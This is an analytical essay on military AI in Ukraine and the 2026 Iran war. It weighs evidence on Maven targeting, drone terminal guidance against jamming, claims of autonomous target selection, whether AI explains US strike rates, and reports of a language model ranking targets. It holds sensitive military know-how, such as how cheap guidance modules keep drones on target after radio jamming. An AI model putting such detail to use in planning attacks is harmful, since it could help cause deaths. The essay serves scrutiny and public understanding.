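AI does two jobs in Ukraine, and accounts of the war often don't distinguish them. At headquarters, software searches images and messages for targets. On a drone, software steers during the last part of the flight. An army can use either without the other. A gun crew with no computer can fire at coordinates from Maven, and a drone that steers itself can hit a tank that a sentry spotted through binoculars. Nearly all the evidence about AI in the Iran war concerns its use at headquarters, while the best case for calling Ukraine the first AI war concerns weapons that guide themselves.

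### Maven in Ukraine

From 2022, Americans used Maven to find Russian equipment and sent the locations to Ukraine as "points of interest" rather than targets, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book. The phrase presumably helped to leave the decision to fire with Ukraine, at least on paper. The US supplied these points on an industrial scale and paid $1 million a month for the cloud computing. Manson writes that the Americans sometimes seemed only a step away from programming Ukraine's weapons.

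In *Command & Deploy*, another review of the book, David recalls that he and other analysts credited the 16 HIMARS rocket launchers that the US sent in 2022 with helping to turn the war that summer. They didn't know that the Ukrainians were using the rockets with Maven. A precise rocket needs precise coordinates, so Maven could well have made the launchers more effective. But Ukraine had other sources of intelligence, and David doesn't say how many targets came from Maven.

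The computer vision was poor at first. A model learns what a tank looks like from labelled pictures, and it may fail when the background or the tank changes. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Improving a single algorithm could take 10,000 images, and somebody had to label each one correctly.

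In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A tool with that accuracy can still be useful if it searches far more images than people could and an analyst checks its results.

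Manson's account of how well the AI recognised Russian equipment is more credible than the more flattering one the public heard at the time. Her sources included people who had built Maven and had little reason to invent failures. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine employs AI to strike Russian positions* (December 2022), which summarises a Washington Post article, reported that the AI recognised the equipment with high precision even under snow or mud.

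In April 2024 The New York Times reported mixed results for Maven, according to a summary in the Kyiv Independent. The system took in data ranging from satellite images to Russian soldiers' Instagram posts, but its operators struggled to get "21st-century data into 19th-century trenches". Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps, called the war "our laboratory". Manson told Hendrix that Maven "still wasn't good enough" in Ukraine, but that its supporters could now argue inside the Pentagon that it was really helpful.

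Besides helping with targeting, Maven analysed social media for signs that people in a given area were losing the will to resist Russia. The results helped the US decide where to direct its support and showed where Ukraine might best send its limited troops and ammunition.

### Ukraine's own software

Ukraine also had its own systems, mainly Delta, which lets soldiers follow the battlefield in real time, practically from a phone. US Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll praised it warmly at a Senate hearing, Baryshnikov reports in *Враг на ладони*, a Russian-language article for Radio Svoboda. Another system, Griselda, sorts thousands of messages from soldiers' group chats and transcribes intercepted Russian calls, then puts the useful parts on Delta's map. Its founder told CSIS that, by his estimate, it removes 99% of the human labour, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities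 for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the most detailed study of Ukrainian military AI up to early 2025.

Delta also has software that detects enemy equipment in drone video. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that the software finds 70% of the equipment that appears in the video and takes 2.2 seconds for each item. The 70% is hard to judge because the ministry does not give the number of false alarms, and a program can find more equipment simply by flagging more objects.

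American companies also contributed to this software. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, visited Kyiv in June 2022, and by early 2024 the Ukrainian military was using the company's software to analyse intelligence and plan operations, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). In January 2026, about five weeks before the attack on Iran, Palantir and the Ukrainian government launched the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure online workspace where Ukrainian companies train and test their own models on recordings from the war. The Dataroom itself doesn't find targets.

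Ukrainian soldiers collected the recordings, which are visual and thermal images of aircraft and drones. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, the ministry's announcement, says the first aim is to help interceptor drones detect and destroy Shaheds, the Iranian-designed long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Military Times' *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026) says Ukraine plans to extend the Dataroom to other kinds of autonomy later. By June more than 100 companies had access, according to ArmyInform's *Over 100 Ukrainian defence-tech firms use Brave1 Dataroom* (2026). The ministry has a separate collection of five million labelled frames for ground targets, including tanks, artillery and infantry. Such data address the weakness Maven had in 2022, because developers can train a model on images of the snow and wreckage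 present where it will be used.

### How a drone keeps to its target after jamming

Not every drone uses AI. Ukraine's most common attack drone, the first-person-view (FPV) drone, is a small aircraft with a camera in its nose and explosives attached. Its pilot watches the video and steers by radio. In September 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reported a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes. That figure doesn't show how many of the drones used AI.

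The radio link between a drone and its pilot is the weak point. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out the pilot's signal within 200 to 300 metres. A drone that approaches a tank at 70 kilometres an hour and loses the signal at 250 metres still has 13 seconds to fly, and in that time it will probably drift off course or crash. A hill or a building can also cut the link as the drone descends.

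AI terminal guidance steers the drone during those last seconds. CSIS watched a demonstration by a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, whose module consists of a camera and a small computer and costs $50 to $100. The pilot finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch, and a red square appears around it. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone. A neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline as the truck turns and grows larger in the picture. The drone no longer needs the pilot's instructions, so jamming the radio does not stop it.

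The pilot has to lock on to the target before the drone reaches the jammer. In combat, Ukrainian systems can recognise a target from about one kilometre away on average, which is more than enough distance. Some drones also have a simpler aid against jamming on the way to the target. The pilot can set the VGI-9 system to hold the drone's height, speed and direction if the signal fails, until the drone leaves the jammed area.

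These systems are less precise than a good pilot with a clear signal, so they will usually hit a tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thinnest. Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 could hit vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. The technology has probably improved since then. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, July 2026) reported that larger drones with AI targeting had been striking Russian supply convoys relentlessly since the spring.

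Weapons could follow a target long before machine learning. From the 1970s, an American pilot could lock the television camera of a Maverick missile onto a tank, fire and turn away. Ukraine got a similar result from a $100 module on a disposable drone, using software that recognises objects rather than just following a patch of contrast.

Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. Some unroll a fibre-optic cable behind them, which lets the pilot control them without a radio signal that could be jammed. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

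### Hit rates and numbers

In a March 2025 CSIS report, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote that AI guidance raises the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to 70–80% (Breaking Defense, 2025). She got these figures by asking people in several military units and companies, some of whom were selling the equipment. Their answers agreed, but she did not run a trial.

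The range is also less precise than it looks. Bondar calls the improvement three- or fourfold, but going from 15 to 75% would be fivefold. She also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed in 30 to 50% of attacks without the software, so for them the improvement would be closer to twofold. Much of the benefit therefore goes to average pilots, who can learn to use the automatic mode in half an hour to a day.

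Even a smaller improvement would save many drones. A unit needs nearly seven drones on average for each hit at a success rate of 15%, but 1.3 at 75%. That fits Bondar's finding that units with AI guidance often use one or two drones on a target where they once used eight or nine.

There is less information about how many drones have the software. In 2024 the Ukrainian military began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones the country produced that year. Axe says large-scale use of the software began in 2025 on short-range FPV drones and in 2026 on larger drones, which attack up to about 150 miles behind the front. The Ukrainian defence ministry's *Smart weapons*, from about the middle of 2026, counts more than 70 AI systems in use and more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones. It says the ministry aims to equip every drone at the front, but it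 doesn't give the current share, which can't be worked out from the number of companies.

### Claims of weapons that choose their own targets

The pilot of a drone with terminal guidance picks the target before the guidance takes over, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. The same is true of the Ukrainian interceptors that Fedorov described in June 2026. According to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, an operator selects a Shahed on a screen and orders the attack, and the interceptor then flies to it and recognises it unaided. *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, another ministry statement, says that one company has automated 95% of an interception. The remaining 5% may well include the decision to attack.

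The best-known early claim that a weapon had selected its own target concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya wrote that drones such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating fighters the year before and could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone on its own, though headlines soon described the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The drones can also attack under a pilot's control, and the panel published no evidence of which mode they had used.

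There is even less evidence for the claim about Israel's drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021. The OECD's *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the drones identified and attacked targets with no human intervention after launch. The summary is labeled as AI-generated and gives no evidence for this. Drones in a swarm can divide up a search area and still leave the choice of target to a soldier. Nearly four years later, CSIS found that Ukraine was still only running small experiments with swarms, despite far more practice with drones than Israel had in 2021.

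The best-documented case occurred on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times that onboard software had chosen the final target. Meduza (2026) summarises their evidence. The drone had a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in its group sent radio signals. It carried a small Nvidia computer with terrain images for navigation, and its code showed the kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

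Operators had directed the drone to that petrol station, where it was supposed to find a propane tank by itself. According to The Insider, it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded short of the station. This resembles the hypothetical case of a drone sent into a valley to attack any missile truck it recognises. Whether the weapon "selected its target" depends on whether one counts the station or the tank as the target.

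All this evidence comes from one side in the war. The Times reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians. The missing antenna is still strong evidence that nobody was steering that drone. But it could have simply flown to a point on a map, so the claim that it selected its own target depends mainly on what the Ukrainians found in the code. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

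Fedorov said that Ukraine's forces were also testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, and Meduza had seen no reports of deaths. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian interview on drone autonomy, says that the Bumblebee, a drone from a company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, can lock onto a target and strike it with or without a pilot. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a National Guard programmer said that the existing technology had "task-level autonomy" and fell short of a fully independent killer robot.

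### LUCAS and Lattice in the Iran war

The main candidate for an autonomous weapon in Iran is LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, developed this one-way attack drone by copying the Shahed. It costs about $35,000, according to Fortune (2026), and was first used in combat on 28 February. Defense News' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026) calls it "autonomous" and says crews can launch it by catapult, rocket or mobile ground system. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, says it has "autonomous AI flight controls and swarm coordination".

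None of these descriptions shows that LUCAS chose its own targets. A drone can fly hundreds of kilometres without a pilot to coordinates that a person entered, as cruise missiles did decades ago. CENTCOM said that the operation in which LUCAS was first used had targeted command centres, air defences, airfields, and missile and drone launch sites. Planners could have determined the coordinates of many of these before the war. A drone that could search for its target would be much more useful against a mobile air defence battery, but CENTCOM has not said that LUCAS attacked one in that way.

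Widjajanto's claim that LUCAS chose its own targets therefore remains unsupported, though nobody has disproved it. On 12 March, a week after Admiral Cooper told Congress the drones were "indispensable", The Washington Times (2026) was still asking what part AI played in the final decision to strike. The software settings from one mission, or a description of how the drone finds its target in the last kilometre, could answer that question in a way that the drone's price and the word "autonomous" can't.

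Lattice, made by the American company Anduril, is software that combines data from many sensors into one picture and lets a person direct several drones or other machines at once. It is more like Maven than LUCAS, although it can also pass instructions to weapons. CENTCOM's fact sheet on the campaign lists no software, so it doesn't confirm that US forces used Lattice against Iran or that Lattice chose a target there. Anduril's descriptions of what Lattice can do wouldn't confirm either point.

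Much of the documented drone use in Iran was more familiar. FPRI's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026) uses CENTCOM videos to show how long-endurance American drones found, watched and destroyed Iranian air defences. In a typical clip, the drone's sensor follows a target, often marks it with a laser, and records a guided bomb or missile hitting it. Sometimes the drone passed the target's location to another aircraft or launcher. American drones had already done most of this over Afghanistan and Iraq. The cheap attack drones were newer, and CFR's *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* treats them as a lesson from Ukraine about using large numbers of accurate, inexpensive weapons.

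### Where Ukraine came first

If the first AI war must be one in which both sides used AI, the war in Ukraine already had a stronger claim than the Iran War. Drones strengthen that claim, because both the Russian and Ukrainian armies put machine vision on them. The Russian Tyuvik, for example, homes in on a target that its operator has chosen, according to ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Each army also had to adapt as the other's drones improved. There is no record of Iran's forces doing anything comparable, even if Russia passed on some of its drone tactics.

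If the test is AI on the weapon itself, the war in Ukraine also came first, provided that steering to a target chosen by a person is enough. Ukrainian forces were already using drones that could do this in large numbers in 2025. If the weapon must choose the target, the answer depends on LUCAS, which first flew in combat in February, more than four months before the Zaporizhzhia strike. Proof that LUCAS chose its own targets that month would put the Iran war first. Without that proof, the strongest candidate is a Russian attack on a petrol station in which the drone missed.

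The use of Maven is the strongest part of the case for Iran as the first AI war and the weakest part of the case for Ukraine. In Ukraine, Maven's models were unreliable, and the US was passing information to another country's army. In Iran, American commanders used the system for their own campaign.

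## Whether AI explains the pace of the strikes

People who call the Iran conflict an AI war usually point to the number of targets that US forces hit in the first 24 hours. General Caine put the number at more than 1,000, according to *US Reveals Epic Fury*, a report on his briefing. RTÉ called that roughly twice the scale of "shock and awe", the bombardment that opened the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and gave a single reason: "Because this is an AI-enabled war." CSIS's explainer on Maven called 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform existed.

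The two claims conflict. If 1,000 targets is double the 2003 figure, American forces could already hit about 500 in a day without Maven, not 100. CSIS may have taken its tenfold figure from an anonymous official in Manson's book, who credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. But faster targeting produces more strikes only if aircraft would otherwise lack targets. If a squadron can fly 50 attacks a day and already has 60 targets, software that finds 600 won't add any attacks, though it may help the squadron choose better targets.

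Manson was more careful about crediting AI. CENTCOM had confirmed to her that it was using AI tools, but she told Hendrix that the first day's thousand targets did not "have to be because of AI".

### From the first day to the ceasefire

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but people could have spent much longer than that on each target. A hundred teams working at once could have kept up that pace while spending almost two and a half hours on each one. If staffs had approved the targets in January, the pace on 28 February does not show how long the approvals took.

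The US military published running totals of targets struck throughout the campaign, and the differences between them give a rough daily pace. The table uses CENTCOM's fact sheets and its updates as reported in WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, Mobility Engineering Tech's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* and Rudaw.

| Period | US total at the end | Targets per day |
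|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000+ | 1,000 |
| Day 2 | 1,250+ | 250 |
| Days 3 and 4 | about 2,000 | 375 |
| Days 5 to 10 | 5,000+ | 500 |
| Days 11 to 13 | about 6,000 | 330 |
| Days 14 to 25 | 9,000+ | 250 |
| Days 26 to 29 | 11,000+ | 500 |
| Days 30 to 38 | 13,000+ | 220 |

The campaign averaged 500 targets a day over its first four days and 342 a day overall. Because CENTCOM rounded its totals, the figures for the shorter periods could easily be wrong by a hundred or more. They broadly agree with a CSIS estimate, quoted in Al-Monitor (2026), that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

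The drop from about 1,000 targets on the first day to about 250 on the second is too large to be explained by rounding. US forces had the same software on both days, but the first day was the opening attack, with aircraft in position, missiles loaded and a list of targets that planners had finished in advance. The first day is therefore the weakest evidence that AI explains the pace, although it is the day most often quoted. A pace of several hundred targets a day in the fourth week is stronger evidence, because by then staffs had used up many of the targets they started with.

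Al-Monitor writes that "it can be assumed" that Maven played a central role in this sustained pace, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

### Four air campaigns in different units

Comparisons with earlier wars often mix counts of targets, sorties, munitions (single bombs or missiles) and aim points (the exact spots that weapons are meant to hit). An attack by two aircraft dropping four bombs on a depot with three bunkers might count as one target, two sorties, three aim points or four munitions.

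| Campaign | Targets | Aim points | Sorties | Munitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq 1991, 43 days | – | – | 38,000 by US Air Force combat aircraft | about 222,000 by all US forces |
| Iraq 2003, 30 days | – | 19,898 | 41,404 of all kinds | 29,199 |
| Gaza 2021, 11 days | 1,500 | – | – | – |
| Iran 2026, US, 38 days | 13,000+ | – | 10,200+ or 13,000+ | – |
| Iran 2026, Israel, 38 days | about 4,000 | about 6,700 "components" | 8,500+ | 18,000 bombs |

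A dash means the row's sources give no such figure. The 1991 figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine. In that war, US Air Force aircraft dropped nearly 160,000 munitions, 72% of the American total. The 2003 row comes from the US Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), which staff compiled in the last days of that war. Its aim-point figure is the sum of five categories. The Gaza total comes from Davies's *Operation Guardian of the Walls*.

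The number of American flights over Iran is uncertain. Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026) reports 13,000 combat flights in the first month, while Martin Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury* reports that the White House later gave a figure of "over 10,200" sorties for all 38 days. The two counts must cover different kinds of flight.

The 1991 figures can't be compared with CENTCOM's total because fewer than 10% of the munitions in that war were precision-guided, and crews often dropped many bombs to destroy one target. The total for Gaza is easier to compare because it also counts targets, and it averages 136 a day. But Israeli aircraft were attacking a strip of land a few minutes from their bases, and there is no reason to think the two militaries defined a target the same way.

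The comparison with 2003 depends on what CENTCOM calls a target. Early in the war, Admiral Cooper said that US forces had used more than 2,000 munitions on nearly 2,000 targets, or roughly one each. The coalition in 2003 used about 1.5 munitions per aim point, and Israel used 4.5 bombs per target in Iran. An American "target" in 2026 was therefore probably closer to an aim point than to a base.

The pace of the strikes does not by itself show that AI was responsible. In Iraq in 2003, the coalition hit 663 aim points a day for a month, nearly twice the American average in Iran, 14 years before the Pentagon began Project Maven, its AI targeting program.

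That comparison isn't quite fair, however, because 15,592 of the 19,898 aim points in 2003 were in attacks on Iraqi ground forces, many of them in support of the troops advancing on Baghdad. The United States fought no such ground campaign in Iran. Without the attacks on ground forces, the 2003 figure falls to 144 aim points a day, less than half the pace in Iran. But that figure is too low for comparison, because the aircraft that carried out those attacks could have bombed other targets instead.

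The claim about the opening day has the same weakness. The U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003) reports that coalition aircraft flew nearly 1,000 strike sorties on 21 March 2003. *Shock and Awe Begins* (2003) quotes General Richard Myers, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, on "several hundred targets" in the hours to come. The first 1,000 targets in Iran could well be double that number. But FlightGlobal's chronology for 22 March lists more than 400 Tomahawk missiles, about 100 air-launched cruise missiles and 700 guided bombs, around 1,200 weapons in all. If the first 1,000 targets in Iran took about one weapon each, the 2003 attack was at least as large in number of weapons.

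Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World Special* reports preparatory attacks on about 1,400 aim points on 19 March 2003. This is hard to reconcile with the US Air Force's statement that the air campaign began two days later.

Cooper's comparison may also have covered more than the American strikes. In the speech quoted by Israel National News, he said US forces had attacked "together with Israel", and in the next sentence that the first 24 hours were "nearly double the scale". If he was including Israel's strikes, he was comparing two air forces with the coalition of 2003. In that case, "nearly double" can't be combined with Caine's thousand targets to show what Maven did for the United States.

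### Scarlet Dragon and the 2,000 people

The other numbers in this argument come from exercises. The claim that 20 people with Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 war comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series that the 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise and now holds three times a year, according to the Pentagon. Soldiers practise finding, checking and attacking targets, first in simulations and eventually with live ammunition against practice targets.

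Its usual source is Probasco (2024), *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for CSET, the Georgetown research centre. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise, but did not run a trial. They studied how the corps and its contractors built the system so quickly, and deliberately left out details of how it is used. The comparison with 2003 takes up two sentences. Probasco doesn't define the "performance" that the 20 people matched, and gives no times, target counts or error rates for either group.

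The figure of 2,000 is also odd because it is close to the size of the entire US air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, where the Air Force counted 1,966 people on 21 March 2003. They ran the whole air war, including the tankers, the airspace and the search for lost crews, and the team that handled urgent targets was only one part of the centre. Probasco writes that the cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, so the comparison may be between 20 people at their screens in an exercise and the centre's entire staff in 2003.

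The old cell's output was modest, too. In 30 days the centre recorded 156 missions against what it called time-sensitive targets (leaders, terrorists and suspected weapons of mass destruction) and another 686 against other mobile or important targets with the same tools, an average of 28 missions a day. At that rate, a team would have needed more than a month to get through the first day's targets in Iran.

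Perhaps the 20 people matched the cell's speed but not its volume. That would be an achievement, since aircraft in 2003 sometimes struck within five minutes of detection. It would also save a great deal of labour, but that would lead to more strikes only if a shortage of staff had been limiting the number of strikes.

A second estimate suggests a smaller saving in staff. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, said on a podcast that a classified study had found that, with Maven, a tenth of the usual staff could plan a campaign as large as the Iraq War. Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff* repeats this from The Economist. At that rate, 200 people could do the work of 2,000, not 20. The first estimate is for hunting urgent targets and the second is for planning a war, so they could both be right, but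 the second, less well-known one is probably the better guide to a long campaign like the one in Iran.

The corps' leaders also hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. In *Kill Chain*, Baker calculates that this leaves 3.6 seconds for each decision, or 72 seconds if 20 people share the work. Probasco writes that the goal included dismissing targets as well as choosing them, which makes the pace less alarming than if every decision were an approval to bomb. A person can dismiss a yellow box around a school bus very quickly. If 950 of the 1,000 decisions were dismissals that took ten seconds each, 20 people would have about 21 minutes of one person's time for each of the other 50. It is unknown whether the work would divide like that, and a tired team might spend ten seconds on every decision.

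The rate of a thousand decisions an hour was a goal for an exercise, not a measurement from Iran. It would amount to 24,000 decisions a day, 24 times the number of targets that US forces hit on the first day.

Probasco also reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm worked less well when the weather changed, and that operators sometimes switched algorithms off when their accuracy dropped. That is a sensible way to use the software, but it also means that Maven's speed in an exercise with good data may not carry over to dusty weather over western Iran.

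### What else could have set the pace

Preparation is the simplest explanation for the pace of the first day's strikes. President Trump gave the order nearly ten hours before the attack began, according to Caine's timeline in California Insider's *How Operation Epic Fury Unfolded*. Ship and bomber crews need their targets before such an order comes, so planners must have chosen most of the first targets by then. Many were also fixed sites. Klare lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Together these make up 38% of the American total, though some air defence units are mobile.

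But preparation can't explain why the strikes would be faster in 2026 than in 2003, since the invasion of Iraq was also planned well in advance. Its commander, General Tommy Franks, said his staff had spent a year on "intense planning", according to the Air Force Association's *Gulf War II* (2003). AI may also have helped prepare the target list for Iran, but that work would not have required anyone to decide in seconds.

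A second possible explanation is the size of the American force around Iran, which CENTCOM calls the largest regional concentration of American firepower in a generation. But it was much smaller than the force that invaded Iraq in 2003. Cooper counted 200 fighters and two aircraft carriers at the start, with more on the way, while the 2003 coalition had 1,801 aircraft, including about 735 fighters. The number of aircraft may explain why the US could strike Iran harder than it struck Iraq and Syria in February 2024, but not why it would strike harder than it did in the 2003 invasion.

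Precision weapons matter more over the longer run. A bomber with 20 satellite-guided bombs can attack 20 different points in one flight, while in 1991 it might have needed all its bombs for one building. By 2003, 68% of the coalition's munitions were guided, and all of those used on the opening night were. Most of this gain therefore came before Maven existed.

The pace of the strikes in Iran closely matches the number of flights. In 2003, fighters and bombers flew 20,733 sorties and hit 19,898 aim points, or about one per flight. In the first month in Iran, CENTCOM counted 12,300 targets and 13,000 combat flights, also about one per flight. If its targets were roughly aim points, a flight hit about as many in 2026 as in 2003, and the pace depended mostly on the number of flights. The comparison is crude, because missiles launched from ships and the ground also hit some of the targets, and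 CENTCOM's "combat flights" may include tankers. If many of them were tankers, attack aircraft hit more targets per flight than in 2003.

The United States also had a much stronger partner than in 2003. British and Australian aircraft flew only about 7% of the sorties in the invasion of Iraq. Israel flew at least 8,500 in Iran, or 40 to 45% of the combined total, depending on the American figure used. CENTCOM's count excludes Israel's strikes, but they left US forces with thousands fewer attacks to carry out and meant that Iran's air defences faced two opponents at once.

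Those defences were already weak, because Israel had attacked many of them in June 2025. Once radars and missile batteries are gone, aircraft can fly closer and drop ordinary guided bombs, which are cheaper and far more plentiful than long-range missiles. On 21 March Cooper credited air superiority and the tankers that allowed US aircraft to "keep constant pressure on the enemy", according to Minot Daily News' *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Air superiority helps to explain the pace of strikes in the fourth week better than on the first day. But Iraq's defences had also been weakened before the 2003 invasion. American aircraft dropped 606 bombs on 391 targets in the preceding nine months, and the US Air Force's chief of staff thought that Iraq's air defences were "pretty much out of business" by March.

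Rules and temperament also affect speed, as some evidence from 2003 suggests. Baker describes Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the team that handled urgent targets. British officers led some of its shifts, under stricter rules than the Americans, and took longer to reconsider the risks before approving an attack. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The study covered a few weeks, so luck may have contributed to that record. But the British and American shifts worked in the same room with the same equipment, so the difference in pace came from the people and their rules.

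Looser rules of engagement could have raised the number of strikes approved in Iran, as they did in Gaza, where the Israeli army accepted more civilian deaths for each junior militant it targeted. The Pentagon has not published its rules for Iran, so outsiders cannot tell how much they contributed to the pace of the strikes.

### Mobile targets, the best case for AI

AI could have made the biggest difference with targets that staffs found during the war, because the Pentagon built Maven for this kind of work. Caine's figure of more than 4,000 dynamic targets comes to about 105 a day. In 2003 the air operations centre recorded 28 missions a day against time-sensitive and dynamic targets. On these numbers, the daily rate in Iran was almost four times as high.

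However, the difference shrinks with a broader definition. *Coalition aircraft flew more than 1,500 sorties over Iraq* (Garamone, 2003) reported that coalition aircraft flew more than 800 strike sorties on 24 March 2003, only 200 of them against planned targets and the other 600 or so against "emerging targets". Most of these 600 never appeared among the centre's 28 missions a day, probably because crews found Iraqi vehicles themselves in areas where they had permission to attack, and needed little help from headquarters.

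Iran's missile launchers were harder to find than tanks in a desert. Iran could hide them in tunnels across a country nearly four times the size of Iraq, and no American troops on the ground were looking for them. Hitting 105 targets a day would be impressive if most were launchers, but Caine's total does not separate launchers from parked trucks or buildings that an analyst had noticed that morning.

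Israel's 2021 operation in Gaza also shows that target-recognition software is not the only way to speed up such attacks. Davies counts 605 attacks on rocket and mortar launchers in 11 days, or 55 a day, and says the time between detection and attack was shorter than ever before. He attributes this to the integration of several airborne sensors and does not mention AI in that explanation. Integrating sensors is also a large part of what Maven does, so some of its advantage may not depend on computer vision.

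AI might have had a large effect on the war while barely changing the daily pace of strikes. Suppose Maven doubled the number of dynamic targets, and that without those extra targets crews would have returned with their bombs. Without Maven, US forces would then have hit 2,000 fewer targets, or 11,000 in all. The average would have fallen by 15%, from 342 a day to about 290, which is too little to change anybody's impression of the campaign. But if the missing 2,000 had included several hundred missile launchers, Iran could have fired many more missiles at Israel and the American bases.

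### The claim that Maven supported almost every strike

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), a commentary for the website Foreign Policy In Focus, says that Maven "supported almost all" of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If AI had found nearly all the targets, most of the rival explanations would matter much less.

Hudson cites a Reuters report and links to an article dated 20 March about the decision to make Maven a program of record. That article can't have contained the figure, because CENTCOM's total was still only a little over 9,000 four days later. The figure may come from a later report, but the linked article supports neither it nor "almost all".

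The official statement that came closest to crediting AI with the pace of the strikes was from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. According to Breaking Defense, he said that the operation "leveraged" Maven to conduct strikes "across the entire battle space, 13,000 targets in 38 days". He did not say for how many of those targets Maven had performed any specific task.

Hudson could still be right in a weak sense. If CENTCOM's headquarters used Maven every day to display targets and pass on orders, nearly every strike probably went through it at some point, even a strike on an airbase that analysts had known about since the 1980s. Radios also supported almost all of the strikes, so the useful figure would be the share of targets that US forces would have missed, or attacked much later, without the AI.

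### What the Pentagon's records could settle

The most useful record would be the number of approved targets still waiting for an aircraft or missile at the end of each day. If hundreds were always waiting, the supply of aircraft and weapons limited the pace, and faster software could have added little. If the list kept running out and crews returned with unused bombs, the speed of targeting limited the pace, and AI could have raised it a great deal. The limit may also have changed during the war, for example from aircraft and weapons in the first week to targeting in the fifth.

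The Pentagon would also need to establish when each target was first recorded and whether a person or an algorithm detected it first. A missile base on file since 2015 and a truck that computer vision detected at dawn each count as one target in CENTCOM's total. Records of when each target was identified, checked, approved and attacked would then show where Maven saved hours and where people were waiting for a refueling tanker.

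A faster pace is only an achievement if the checking was as good as before. Manson told Hendrix that the military would have to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to confirm a target. The number of targets reviewers rejected also matters, because a staff can raise its pace by rejecting fewer. None of this is public, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* concludes that the degree of human oversight over the AI functions used in Iran "remains unclear".

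Even complete records would not show how the same campaign would have gone without Maven. The Pentagon could get closer to an answer by comparing staffs that received a new Maven tool during the war with staffs still waiting for it. If both had similar targets and enough aircraft, and only the first group sped up, the tool would be the likely reason.

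## What the language models did

Computer vision has been part of Maven since 2017, but Claude, a language model, was added only in late 2024. If any of the software was new to a major war in 2026, it was probably the language model. Published accounts agree that Maven contained one, but disagree about whether it helped choose targets or only handled related text.

### The conflicting accounts

The Washington Post published the most influential account in the first week of the war. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprints its opening, in which three people familiar with Maven said the system helped choose and rank targets in real time. Two of them said most parts of the military now used Claude with Maven every day. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds that, according to the Post, the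 system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* dates this work to before the first strikes.

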